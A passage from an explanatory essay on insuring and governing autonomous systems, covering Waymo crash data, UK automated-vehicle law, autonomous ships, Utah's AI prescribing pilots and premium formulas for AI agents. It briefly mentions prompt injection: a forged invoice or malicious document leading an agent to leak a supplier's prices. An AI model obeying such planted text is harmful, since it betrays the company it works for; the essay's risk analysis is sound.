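Liability claims may have fallen further than crashes because a liability insurer generally pays only when its policyholder is at fault, while a crash count includes collisions that other drivers caused. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

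By September 2026 Waymo was reporting 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Waymo's figure covers more than ten times the mileage in the claims study, but it measures crashes rather than what insurers paid.

These results may not apply to other driverless cars. American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily reported its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does without mileage by comparing the types of crash that different companies report. That method includes every company, but it can't show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

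Insurers also need to know what crashes cost. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, believes insurers need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they price automated miles differently. Driverless cars carry expensive sensors that minor impacts can damage. If crashes fell by 68% but the average crash cost twice as much, total losses would fall by only 36%.

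### Half price when the software drives

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would cut its per-mile rate by about half while a Tesla's Full Self-Driving system is on, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). The offer began in Arizona, with Oregon to follow in February. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, so it belongs at Level 2.

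Lemonade collects mileage data directly from the car, with the customer's permission, and separates miles driven by software from miles driven by hand. The car needs a recent version of Tesla's hardware and software. An insurer could price cover for an invoice agent similarly, with one rate for payments the clerk approves and another for payments in automatic mode, instead of assigning the agent to a single step.

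Customers save less than half of their total premium because Lemonade's pay-per-mile policies also have a fixed base rate, as NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* explains. For example, if the base rate were $40 a month and each mile normally cost 6 cents, a customer who drove 1,000 miles would pay $100. If the software drove half of those miles at 3 cents each, the bill would be $85, or 15% less.

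Tesla's own insurance arm offers a smaller discount than Lemonade. According to Electrek, customers who use the system for at least half of their driving get at most 10% off, and only on some parts of the cover. Tesla presumably knows more about its cars than Lemonade does, so Lemonade's larger discount may be partly marketing.

Lemonade bases its discount on Tesla's figures, which show 52% fewer crashes overall when the system is on. The reduction is 63% away from highways but only 14% on them, so a flat 50% discount looks generous for highway driving. Drivers choose when to use the system, and if they switch it off in difficult conditions, its crash figures come from easier miles. The figures also measure a car and an attentive driver together, so they don't show how safe the software would be without supervision.

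### New cities and new software

Waymo's record is also hard to use for pricing insurance in places where it has never operated, because its crash rate varies widely between cities. Jang examined 648 reported Waymo crashes, many of them minor, from June 2025 to April 2026. The overall rate was 5.59 crashes per million miles, ranging from 2.90 in Phoenix to 10.15 in Austin.

Actuaries handle such differences with credibility theory, which blends a city's own record with the overall average. The weight on the city's own record is

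Z = w / (w + K)

where *w* is the number of miles driven there. *K* is larger when results within a city are noisy and smaller when the cities truly differ. Phoenix had 46.6 million miles and a weight of 0.455, so its estimated rate is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59, or 4.37. Austin had only 7.3 million miles and a weight of 0.115, so its estimate is about 6.1, much closer to the average than to its own record.

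For a new city, Jang gives more weight to data from cities with similar roads and traffic. The results are still very uncertain, with a 95% range for Miami of 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. The middle estimate, 0.68, is a poor basis for a price because it is lower than the rate in any of the four cities with a record. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take data from about twelve cities to tell reliably whether this measure of similarity works better than a simpler one.

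Software updates cause a related problem, because each release can change a driverless car's risk overnight, while human drivers as a group change slowly. Jang found three software versions in less than a year of data. An invoice agent's model can change just as suddenly. Companies probably also differ at least as much as Phoenix and Miami do.

### Who pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the people who are hurt. They don't have to prove that anyone drove carelessly or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

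The insurer can limit what it pays the policyholder in a few situations, for example if the policyholder altered the software in breach of the policy or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if the government has authorised its type, and a company known as the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in late 2027, so its practical effect is still uncertain.

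Under this legislation, more autonomy can make compensating victims simpler. After a crash involving a supervised system like Tesla's, the parties still argue over whether the driver was at fault. Once a car legally drives itself, the insurer pays the victim first and pursues the manufacturer later.

The rule wouldn't help a company that loses its own money, though. The 2018 Act doesn't require the insurer to pay for damage to the automated vehicle, so even this law protects outsiders more fully than the owner. If Parliament passed the same rule for AI agents, a supplier defamed by the invoice agent might be paid promptly, but the company would still need to find cover for the $400,000 its agent sent to a thief.

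A contract can also settle who pays. In March 2026, Marsh (2026) announced an insurance programme for driverless vehicles on Uber's platform. The underwriter is Apollo's ibott division, which also offers liability cover for AI agents. One master policy covers Uber's partners, including software developers, fleet operators and vehicle makers. It provides primary liability cover, which pays first, and excess cover, which pays once the primary limit is reached. A single policy reduces the risk that several insurers each tell an injured passenger to claim from another.

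Marsh says the partners get "preferred rates" that reflect their safety performance, but its announcement doesn't give prices, limits or exclusions. The announcement is good evidence that an insurer will cover highly autonomous vehicles, but weaker evidence that the cover is cheap or broad.

Motor liability insurance is also compulsory in Britain and almost every American state. A taxi company that can't find cover can't legally operate, so the services on the road are those that insurers were willing to cover. Businesses can generally run an invoice agent without insurance, which gives insurers more freedom to exclude it.

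### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, uses four degrees of autonomy. West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* summarises them:

1. Seafarers on board operate the ship with help from automated systems.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers on board.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, with no seafarers on board.
4. The ship makes its own decisions and acts on them.

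*Autonomous Ships*, by the shipping industry association BIMCO, points out that the degrees aren't a hierarchy and that a ship can change degree during a voyage. A captain on shore might make every decision for a third-degree ship, while software runs some functions unsupervised on a first-degree ship. An insurer that charged more for each higher degree would partly be charging for the absence of a crew.

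In May 2026 the IMO adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships, and it took effect on 1 July. The code applies even with crew on board, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) explains that the ship's master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even from shore.

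The code also uses an "operational envelope", meaning the conditions in which a ship can safely operate in a given mode. IACS (2026), an association of the bodies that inspect and classify ships, lists it among the code's core concepts. Like a Level 4 car's permitted conditions, the envelope gives an insurer a definite set of operating conditions to cover.

The IMO plans to adopt binding rules by July 2030 and bring them into force in January 2032. Before then, it will run a trial period to collect evidence from ships that use the voluntary code. Several delegations called the schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, according to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. In May, the committee ran out of time to design the trial period and invited proposals for its December 2026 session.

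Shipowners usually insure their liability for injured crew, damaged cargo and pollution through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers that the owners control. In May 2026, West P&I, one of these clubs, said the rules for autonomous ships were still being developed and no mandatory ones were in force.

That describes regulation and does not promise that claims will be paid. Clubs usually make cover conditional on a ship's safety certificates, so an owner's first problem may be getting approval for a crewless ship from the country where it is registered. The owner would also want written confirmation that the club accepts the ship with no master on board. Without published claims or prices, we can tell that shipping insurers and regulators are preparing for autonomy, but not whether cover will shrink.

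### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has let AI systems take over part of a doctor's job in two pilots. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. The company reportedly has malpractice insurance, a form of professional liability cover, that extends to the AI's decisions. This would be important because older policies of this kind may require a human error. But a report that cover exists doesn't show its limit, its exclusions or how the insurer would judge whether an AI had been negligent.

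The second pilot, by Nolla Health, began in October 2026 and covers new prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), from Becker's Hospital Review, the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and supervision loosens in stages:

| Patients | What the physician does | Closest step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | 3 |
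| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | 4 |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | 4 |

The stages are short, so they will mainly reveal common mistakes. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 clean cases, it could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 6 patients in every 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams but wouldn't be for chemotherapy.

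Weekly samples catch repeated mistakes much better than isolated ones. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions in a week and a physician checks 20 at random. A single bad prescription has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If a faulty update affects 10 prescriptions, the sample has about a 66% chance of including at least one, and the overall chance of catching the fault rises each week it continues.

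The pilot's results could give an insurer a record of how the same system performs as human supervision decreases, which is missing for most AI agents. Physicians would need to review the cases equally carefully at each stage, though, or the AI could appear to improve only because they were finding fewer of its mistakes.

### What an office agent lacks

The better-insured systems tend to have a bounded task, a clear party who pays claims first, data on how much they are used, and permission to operate that expands in stages. Waymo's taxis come closest to having all four. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, then began limited operation in Austin in 2024.

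| System | Bounded task | First payer | Data on use | Permission in stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's taxis | Driving in approved areas | The motor liability insurer | Miles, published voluntarily | City by city |
| Autonomous cargo ships | Voyages within an operational envelope | The owner, usually backed by its P&I club | Little so far | Voluntary code, then binding rules |
| Utah's prescribing pilots | A limited list of medicines | Probably the provider's malpractice insurer | Number of prescriptions | Less review as cases accumulate |
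| General-purpose office agent | Often none | Depends on the loss and the contracts | Rarely comparable between companies | Up to the deployer |

A general-purpose office agent often has no bounded task. A self-driving taxi only drives, but an agent with access to a company's email, files and bank account might pay a bill, rewrite a contract and delete a database on the same day. Each action could fall under a different policy, and a good record with invoices is weak evidence of how the agent handles contracts.

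AI agents have no good equivalent of the mile as a measure of exposure. An insurer could count an agent's actions, but one might rename a file and the next might send $400,000. Even if every company published its total, a company whose agents took a million actions wouldn't necessarily have more exposure than one whose agents took a thousand.

Who pays first is also unclear. If a malicious document leads the agent to email a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, the supplier might sue the company. The company might blame the agent's vendor, which might blame the firm that built the model. No law like Britain's 2018 Act makes one insurer pay the supplier before the parties settle who is liable.

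Driverless cars carry accumulation risk too, because a bad update could affect a whole fleet at once. But Waymo can withdraw its cars, and its insurers know roughly how many there are and where they operate. A fault in a general-purpose model could affect thousands of companies that do completely different things.

Staged permission is the easiest feature to copy, because a company can introduce it without a new law or shared data. The invoice agent could start with payments of up to $500 to ten known suppliers and get a higher limit after several months of checked results. Its task would be bounded, so the number and value of its payments would be a reasonable measure of exposure. An insurer could learn much more from that record than from the same model's work as a general assistant with access to the whole office.

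## Using a scale to underwrite and price

An insurer with a record of checked payments would still have to use it, along with the agent's place on the scale, to set a premium, a limit and conditions. Zhu thinks autonomy should weigh heavily in these decisions, as a "first-order rating variable". A rating variable, or rating factor, is a feature of the customer, such as a driver's age, that raises or lowers the premium.

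Zhu bases this conclusion on reasoning about how losses happen, not on claims data. Motor insurers can show from their own claims that young drivers crash more often, but nobody can yet compare companies at step 3 with those at step 4 in the same way.

Collecting the evidence would take a while. Suppose 2% of companies at step 3 and 3% at step 4 make a claim each year. An insurer with 1,000 customers at each step would expect 20 claims a year at step 3 and 30 at step 4, but chance could easily produce a gap that size. The insurer would need roughly 2,000 customers at each step before the expected gap reached two standard deviations. It would also have to compare companies with similar payment volumes, or it might mistake the effect of more payments for the effect of more autonomy.

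Insurers will also lose the evidence if they file early AI claims as ordinary cyber or professional losses, so Zhu wants them to record AI-specific causes from the start. AIUC, the AI insurer, made a similar suggestion in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's proposed incident records would include how a company had configured the agent and whether human oversight failed.

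### What an underwriter would ask

Until claims data exist, Zhu would have insurers combine five layers of evidence. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Layer | What it covers | For the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | Use, sector, volume, autonomy, permissions | 10,000 payments a year worth $50 million, half of them unreviewed |
| Controls | Approvals, narrow permissions, logs, ways to undo actions | The clerk's tested catch rate and the daily spending limit |
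| Scenarios | A library of plausible losses | A forged invoice, a repeated decimal error, a day without the model |
| Severity | What similar claims cost in other lines of insurance | Past claims for payments that employees sent to thieves |
| Dependencies | Shared models, cloud services and software | How many other customers use the same model |

The exposure layer includes autonomy, but the approvals that largely determine it are listed under controls. An insurer that recorded only "step 4" would have a small part of the information in one layer.

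Trout and colleagues turn much the same information into questions for a customer. (The lead author works for AIUC, which would benefit if insurers adopted the report's approach.) Besides the customer's revenue and sector, an underwriter might ask:

- Does the agent deal with outsiders or only with staff?
- Does it recommend actions or carry them out, and how much do people oversee it?
- Does it work alone or with other agents?
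- Does it handle text, code, images, voice or tools?
- How open-ended is its job?
- How much does it transform what it receives? (Copying an invoice number into a form is a small change. Drafting a contract from a page of notes is a large one.)

Autonomy is one of several items here, and Trout and colleagues suspect that some of the most useful information is about people. They would ask who manages AI risk, what powers that person has, and whether they can explain the agent's main safeguards. Two companies could both run invoice agents at step 4 with a $5,000 ceiling, but at one, nobody might know who can raise it.

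Customers often answer questionnaires wrongly, through misunderstanding or dishonesty, and the answers go out of date. Trout and colleagues would therefore add technical tests. Benchmarks compare an agent with others on standard tasks. A performance evaluation measures how often the agent fails at its actual job, for example on old invoices. Red teaming means attacking the agent, perhaps with forged invoices that contain hidden instructions, to find out how bad a failure could be. For a team of agents, chaos testing feeds bad output from one agent to the others to see whether they catch it or pass it on.

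### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The table explains each term and gives it an invented value for the invoice agent at step 5.

| Term | Meaning | Possible source | Invented value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Cost of an incident | Incident records, claims for similar human errors, red teaming | $5,000 |
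| Probability | Chance of an incident each time the agent acts | Performance evaluations, and later claims data | 0.5% |
| Exposure | How much the company uses the agent | Payment counts, or usage data from the model provider | 10,000 payments |
| System specification | Features and safeguards that make it more or less risky | Audits and the underwriter's questions | 0.9 |
| Sector | How costly errors are in that industry | Losses in the industry | 1.2 |
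| Accumulation loading | Extra charge for failures that many customers share | Models of shared dependence | 1.1 |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium kept as profit | The insurer's choice | 10% |

Multiplying the first three terms gives the expected loss of $250,000. The next three raise it to $297,000, and dividing by 0.9 gives a premium of $330,000. A real formula would also need a term for the insurer's expenses.

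Autonomy could enter this formula in several places, so an insurer could count it twice. At step 4, the clerk's reviews already reduce the number and average size of the wrong payments. An insurer that measured those losses with the clerk at work, and then gave a discount for human oversight under "system specification", would credit the same reviews twice.

A discount would also be poorly suited to a difference this large. In the invoice example, moving from step 5 to step 4 cuts the expected loss by about 85%. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security. The insurer would do better to estimate the loss separately for each arrangement and keep discounts for smaller differences, such as a stronger defence against prompt injection.

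Accumulation is the least certain term. Trout and colleagues think shared failures are a low or manageable risk for now, partly because insurers can exclude them, but expect that to change quickly. A multiplier also prices rare disasters imprecisely, because two customers with the same expected loss would pay the same even if one could lose $300,000 in a bad year and the other $5 million.

### Certificates and fire ratings

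Few insurers could afford to run all these tests on every small customer. Trout and colleagues hope that certification against a specialised standard would replace much of this testing, and AIUC has written such a standard, called AIUC-1. According to Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. An accredited firm audits the certified company every year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. The auditors include Schellman and BSI, the British standards organisation, which checks a company's governance and operational controls.

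AIUC-1 is more specific than its main alternatives. For example, it requires particular safeguards against hallucinations, such as filters that compare an agent's statements with its sources, and the agent must pass outside tests. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends safeguards against hallucinations but offers no certification. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that AIUC-1's detail places a heavier burden on companies and means that its requirements keep changing.

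An insurer can learn little about an agent's autonomy from a certificate alone. Trout and colleagues point out that a certified agent trading for a broker carries very different risks from one summarising documents for a law firm. The insurer would still need to know what the agent is allowed to do and who checks it.

AIUC's founders compare their work to car crash tests. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," Rune Kvist of AIUC told Fortune (2025). Zeltser questions AIUC-1's independence. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor chooses which agent and tools the audit covers. The vendor also picks the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

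AIUC replies that it would suffer if certified agents caused losses. That incentive is real but weaker than it sounds, because the insurers that back its policies would pay the claims. AIUC would suffer mainly if those insurers withdrew their support.

An older example shows that insurers can create a trusted standard. In 1894 American property insurers, worried about fires from electrical equipment, founded Underwriters Laboratories to test products. In practice, its mark became necessary for getting insurance and for selling products in many shops, although it was not legally required. The laboratory differs from a single company certifying its own customers because insurers founded it as a group and no longer fund it.

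Trout and colleagues also want a rating schedule like the one American insurers use for fire protection. The Insurance Services Office scores each community from 0 to 105.5 on its emergency communications, fire department and water supply, and property insurers charge less in communities with better scores. A schedule for AI agents would give each agent a single score based on its safeguards, monitoring and test results, and on the company's governance.

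Points would clearly reward customers for each improvement. They could also hide a serious weakness, since an agent with excellent logs and no spending limit might score as well as one with ordinary logs and a firm limit. An insurer could avoid this by requiring a few controls instead of awarding points for them. An agent's score would also go out of date faster than a town's, because software updates can change an agent more often than a town changes its water supply.

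### Pricing from a record of actions

Xu and colleagues base the premium on what the agent did rather than on a questionnaire or a certificate. Their unit of insurance is one task by one customer's agent, together with the record of every action the agent took. They turn that record into a premium in four steps.

**Sorting the actions.** Software labels each action as, for example, reading, writing, sending a message, changing a database, moving money or deleting.

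**Scoring them.** Each action gets a score

r = α × (w₁β + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

where *α* is irreversibility, *β* is how much the action could affect (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), *γ* is uncertainty, *δ* is the action's timing within the task, and *ε* is how clearly the records would show that the agent caused a loss. The weights *w* vary by type of work. Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, an action that the company can fully undo scores zero. By default, reading has an irreversibility of 0, a deletion with a way to restore the data 0.70, an email to an outsider 0.80, a completed payment 0.90 and a permanent deletion 1.

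**Estimating the claim.** The score for the whole task, *R*, puts 60% of the weight on the average action and 40% on the worst ones. A standard S-shaped curve converts *R* into a probability of failure. The expected claim is then

probability of failure × strength of the evidence × insured share × average payment after the deductible and up to the limit

**Setting the premium.** The insurer adds a loading to the expected claim, plus a charge for the tail loss, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases:

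P = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × tail loss

In one worked example, an agent repairs some software and then makes a bulk change to a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, an edit scores 0.081, and the database change scores 0.621. The task score is 0.290, and the probability of failure is 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Adding a 5% loading, 30% of the $18,327 tail loss and $50 for administration brings the premium to $12,324.

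That is 42% of the amount at stake in a single job, so few companies would buy the cover. The price also depends heavily on the scoring rules. This example gives the 40% weight to the single worst action, but elsewhere Xu and colleagues define that part of the score as the average of the worst fifth of actions. In a ten-action record, that means averaging the worst two, which would lower the probability of failure from 22% to about 13%.

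Human approval isn't one of the five features, but Xu and colleagues would let an insurer lower an action's irreversibility score if an approval process makes the action easier to stop. They would also require customers to declare their agents' level of autonomy. Oddly, weak records reduce the expected claim, because a company can't recover a loss it can't prove. An insurer that followed the formula mechanically might therefore charge a company less for keeping poor logs.

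### How far the results can be trusted

Xu and colleagues compared their method, which bases the price on action records, with charging every user of the same AI product one price. In 25,000 simulated tasks, the single price differed from the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, while the price based on action records differed by $569. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 a task. In a further simulation, those customers left, which raised the price for everyone who stayed.

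The simulation made this improvement likely because it gave each task a hidden probability of failure and generated the action scores from that probability, with some random noise. Real records were less helpful. On 5,000 real coding tasks, the method ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of actions reached 67.6%.

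The scores also ranked simulated tasks in nearly the right order of risk, with a rank correlation of 0.948, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing irreversibility lowered this to 0.751, a much bigger drop than removing any other feature caused. Irreversibility and the extent of an action's effects alone gave 0.921. If real losses behave similarly, an insurer could learn a lot by asking which actions the company can undo.

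Experts reviewed the labels for 300 real coding tasks and left 295 unchanged. They were checking suggested labels rather than choosing their own, which tends to raise agreement. They found the reasoning about losses fully convincing in 53.7% of cases and at least partly convincing in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the review supports their rules but not the dollar amounts.

On the 1,000 real coding records, intervening only where the benefit exceeded the cost cut the tail loss by 72%, to about $3,100, and affected 18.8% of tasks. A simpler rule of intervening whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool affected 25.7% of tasks and left a tail loss of about $5,000. Accurate pricing without intervention didn't reduce the tail loss, because a premium only moves a loss to the insurer.

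All these dollar figures come from the simulation or the researchers' rules. They are useful for comparing pricing methods, but an insurer couldn't use them to set a premium.

### Why a bounded role is easier to insure

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can cover an agent in a defined role but not a general-purpose agent. A role has a fixed kind of task, limited permissions, and a history of comparable records. Their examples of roles include translation, coding, and compliance reviews.

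To be confident that action records improve its prices, an insurer needs a number of records proportional to *d*, the number of features that describe a task. In a defined role, *d* is at most the number of features per action times the maximum number of actions per task. If the invoice agent's actions have 10 features each and no invoice takes more than 20 actions, *d* is at most 200. A general office assistant with 100 features per action and tasks of up to 1,000 actions could have a *d* of 100,000, so the insurer would need 500 times as many records, other things being equal.

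Software can compress a complicated record into a few numbers, and Xu and colleagues accept that prediction may then be possible. But they argue that a customer and a claims adjuster also need to understand what the policy covers and why the price is what it is, which they couldn't learn from a compressed score. This is a good reason to prefer defined roles, but it doesn't prove that general agents are uninsurable. The theorem gives a number of records that is enough, but fewer might also work.

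A bounded role can still involve high autonomy. An agent that pays every invoice unsupervised has a narrow job but operates at step 5. Once it can also add suppliers and negotiate prices, its role is much harder to define. A company could then insure the payments as one role and leave the negotiations uninsured.

### Premiums for the invoice agent

Xu and colleagues' premium formula also works for a whole year of payments. Suppose an insurer charges the expected loss plus 20%, and adds 5% of the tail loss, which here means the average loss in the worst 5% of years. The policy has no deductible and a limit high enough to cover every loss. The expected losses come from the earlier example, and the tail losses are invented.

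| | Step 4 | Step 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected yearly loss | $36,250 | $250,000 |
| Expected loss plus 20% | $43,500 | $300,000 |
| Tail loss | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 5% of the tail loss | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| **Premium** | **$58,500** | **$375,000** |

Moving to step 5 would save the company $16,667 in clerks' wages but add $316,500 to its premium, so the company would have a strong reason to keep the reviews.

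The premium at step 4 depends on how many errors the clerk catches. If the clerk caught 50% of errors instead of 90%, the expected loss would be $131,250 and the premium would be $172,500, nearly three times as much.

The premium also depends on how the company sets up step 4. Suppose the company stopped reviewing payments but capped the agent's daily spending, which cut the tail loss to $300,000. The agent would be at step 4, since it acts alone within a limit, but its premium would be $315,000. Premiums for two agents at the same step could therefore differ by more than $250,000.

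The 5% tail charge may be much too low. When Xu and colleagues charged 30% of the tail loss, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of their simulated portfolios. Charging the full tail loss raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. An insurer with its own capital and reinsurance could manage with a lower charge, though it would have to pay for the capital and reinsurance.

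### Customers who misreport their controls

With $316,500 at stake, a company has a reason to describe its step 5 agent as step 4. It might also do so by mistake if the manager filling in the form doesn't know the clerk has switched on automatic payments.

In a precedent from cyber insurance, Travelers issued a policy in April 2022 to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. Reed Smith (2022) puts the policy's limit at $1 million. The chief executive had signed an application stating that the company used multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, for administrative access. A ransomware attack followed in May. Travelers investigated and alleged that multifactor authentication protected only the firewall, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

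Travelers sued in July, asking the court to cancel the policy as if it had never existed, which lawyers call rescission. The manufacturer agreed in August, so the allegations never went to trial. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application questions* explains that American insurers can generally rescind a policy over a false statement if the truth would have affected their decision to accept the risk. They can do so even if the customer didn't lie on purpose or the false statement had nothing to do with the claim.

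A company that misreported its invoice agent's approvals could therefore lose cover for an unrelated data breach, if one policy covered both. The threat of rescission encourages careful answers, but insurers rescind only after a loss, and doing so can punish an honest mistake severely. Rescission also does little for the insurer's other customers, whose premiums have been based on wrong information.

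Checking the settings beforehand would be better for both sides. An insurer could ask for an export of the agent's permissions and a sample of its logs instead of relying on a signed statement. Zhu suggests a policy schedule that lists each covered agent with its approved tools and permissions. Zhu also suggests a clause requiring the company to keep approval records and logs. If the company later switched off approvals, the schedule would at least show what the insurer had agreed to cover.

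### Large price jumps at a boundary

A company could exploit the gap between steps without lying. It could set the invoice agent's ceiling at $10 million, far above any invoice it receives, and truthfully say that the agent acts within a limit. If the insurer priced by step alone, this meaningless limit would save the company $316,500.

The insurer can avoid the jump by pricing the quantities behind the step. In the invoice example, if *u* is the share of the money that nobody reviews and the clerk catches 90% of errors in the rest, the expected loss is

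$250,000 × [u + 0.1 × (1 − u)]

This gives an expected loss of $25,000 when the clerk reviews everything, $36,250 when 5% of the money goes unreviewed, and $250,000 when all of it does. Each additional percentage point of unreviewed money adds $2,250 to the expected loss, or $2,700 to the premium with the 20% loading. The insurer could set the tail charge separately, based on the most the agent can send before somebody has to check.

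The $10 million ceiling would then save nothing, because it would leave *u* at 100%. The steps would still help sort applications, since an agent at step 1 or 2 can't send money and this calculation wouldn't be needed for it.

### Permissions that change during the policy

A business policy usually lasts a year, but a company can change an agent's permissions in a minute. One of Zhu's sample clauses would require the customer to tell the insurer about any important change that expands autonomy, connects new software, removes approvals or greatly increases the number of transactions. Zhu warns against applying the clause to every routine adjustment, because that would send the insurer too many notices and give it excuses to refuse claims.

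The clause suits a deliberate decision, such as raising the ceiling from $5,000 to $50,000, better than it suits a clerk switching to automatic mode for an afternoon. For temporary switches like that, the insurer could base the premium on the highest mode available to the clerk, or charge a separate rate for each mode, as Lemonade does.

The model can also change without the customer's decision. Xu and colleagues want policies to state whether cover continues under a new model version, and insurers to reassess the risk after a major upgrade. They also describe a premium that changes with the agent's record as it works. In the database example, the estimated probability of failure rises from 4.7% to 22.6% when the agent changes the live data, so the premium would rise almost fivefold during the job. Companies buy insurance partly to avoid sudden costs, so they would probably prefer a fixed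 price and an automatic pause before the dangerous action.

Trout and colleagues think insurers will eventually get much of this information from model providers and cloud companies. A provider could report which model version a customer uses, how often its agent takes high-impact actions, and whether human checkpoints work as designed. The insurer would learn of a change in days instead of at renewal. Customers would have to agree to share the data, though. A provider's records might also show that the clerk approved a payment but not whether the clerk had read the invoice.

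### Less care once insured

Even if a policy is priced correctly at the start, moral hazard can make the price wrong later. One of Zhu's clauses would make documented human confirmation a condition of cover for important transactions. That would stop a company from removing approvals, but a clerk who clicked "approve" without looking would still satisfy the clause.

Leaving the company with part of every loss gives it a reason to do real reviews, because with full insurance it would save nothing by preventing losses. Xu and colleagues suggest coinsurance of 20%, under which the company would bear a fifth of each loss. Reviewing a $9,500 invoice prevents an expected loss of $42.75, so the company's share of the saving would be $8.55, more than the $3.33 the review costs.

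Coinsurance restores only part of the company's incentive to review invoices. Without insurance, a review saves the company more than it costs on any invoice above about $740. With 20% coinsurance, that is true only above about $3,700, so the company has no direct financial reason to review invoices between those amounts. The insurer could require reviews in that range, or let the company skip them and charge for the added losses.

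Insurers can also keep checking after they sell the policy. Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurers that continuously scan their customers' systems and warn them of weaknesses. As evidence that this works, they note that the best quarter of American cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than the market as a whole. But they define the best quarter as the insurers with the lowest such share, so the group would pay out less than the market even if the difference were due to luck.

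A survey of German businesses is somewhat more persuasive. Cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with about 250% across the economy. The insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with, so the survey doesn't show how much of the difference came from their insurers.

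## Using a scale in regulation and company governance

Insurers can influence only companies that want to buy their policies, but regulators and managers can use a scale more widely by attaching duties to its levels. A drafting tool might need only a usage policy, while an agent that pays suppliers without human approval might need a spending limit, a log, a tested off switch and a manager responsible for it. Duties should rise with both autonomy, which affects how often errors go uncaught, and authority, which affects how much those errors cost.

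### Certificates that cap an agent's level

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates based on their five levels. Each certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The issuer would be a third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit like METR, or a for-profit company.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. If the results didn't support the case, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case and try again.

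A certificate could lapse whenever the agent or its surroundings changed, for example if the agent gained a tool that can alter a database. The developer would then have to reapply, although minor updates could get a quicker review. Suppose the model behind the invoice agent changes six times a year and each review takes three weeks. The agent would have no valid certificate for 18 weeks of the year unless the developer held back the updates, some of which might fix security flaws.

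The developer would hold the autonomy certificate, but the deployer controls many of the settings. In 2026, a configuration mistake connected Anthropic's test models to the real internet without anyone noticing. A certificate for those models would probably have lapsed because their surroundings had changed, but nobody would have known to stop relying on it. A certificate would also cover only the agent's autonomy, not its authority.

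### Singapore's framework for agents

The Singapore government's guidance for companies covers AI agents' authority as well as their autonomy. The digital ministry (MDDI) announced it in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The media and technology regulator revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

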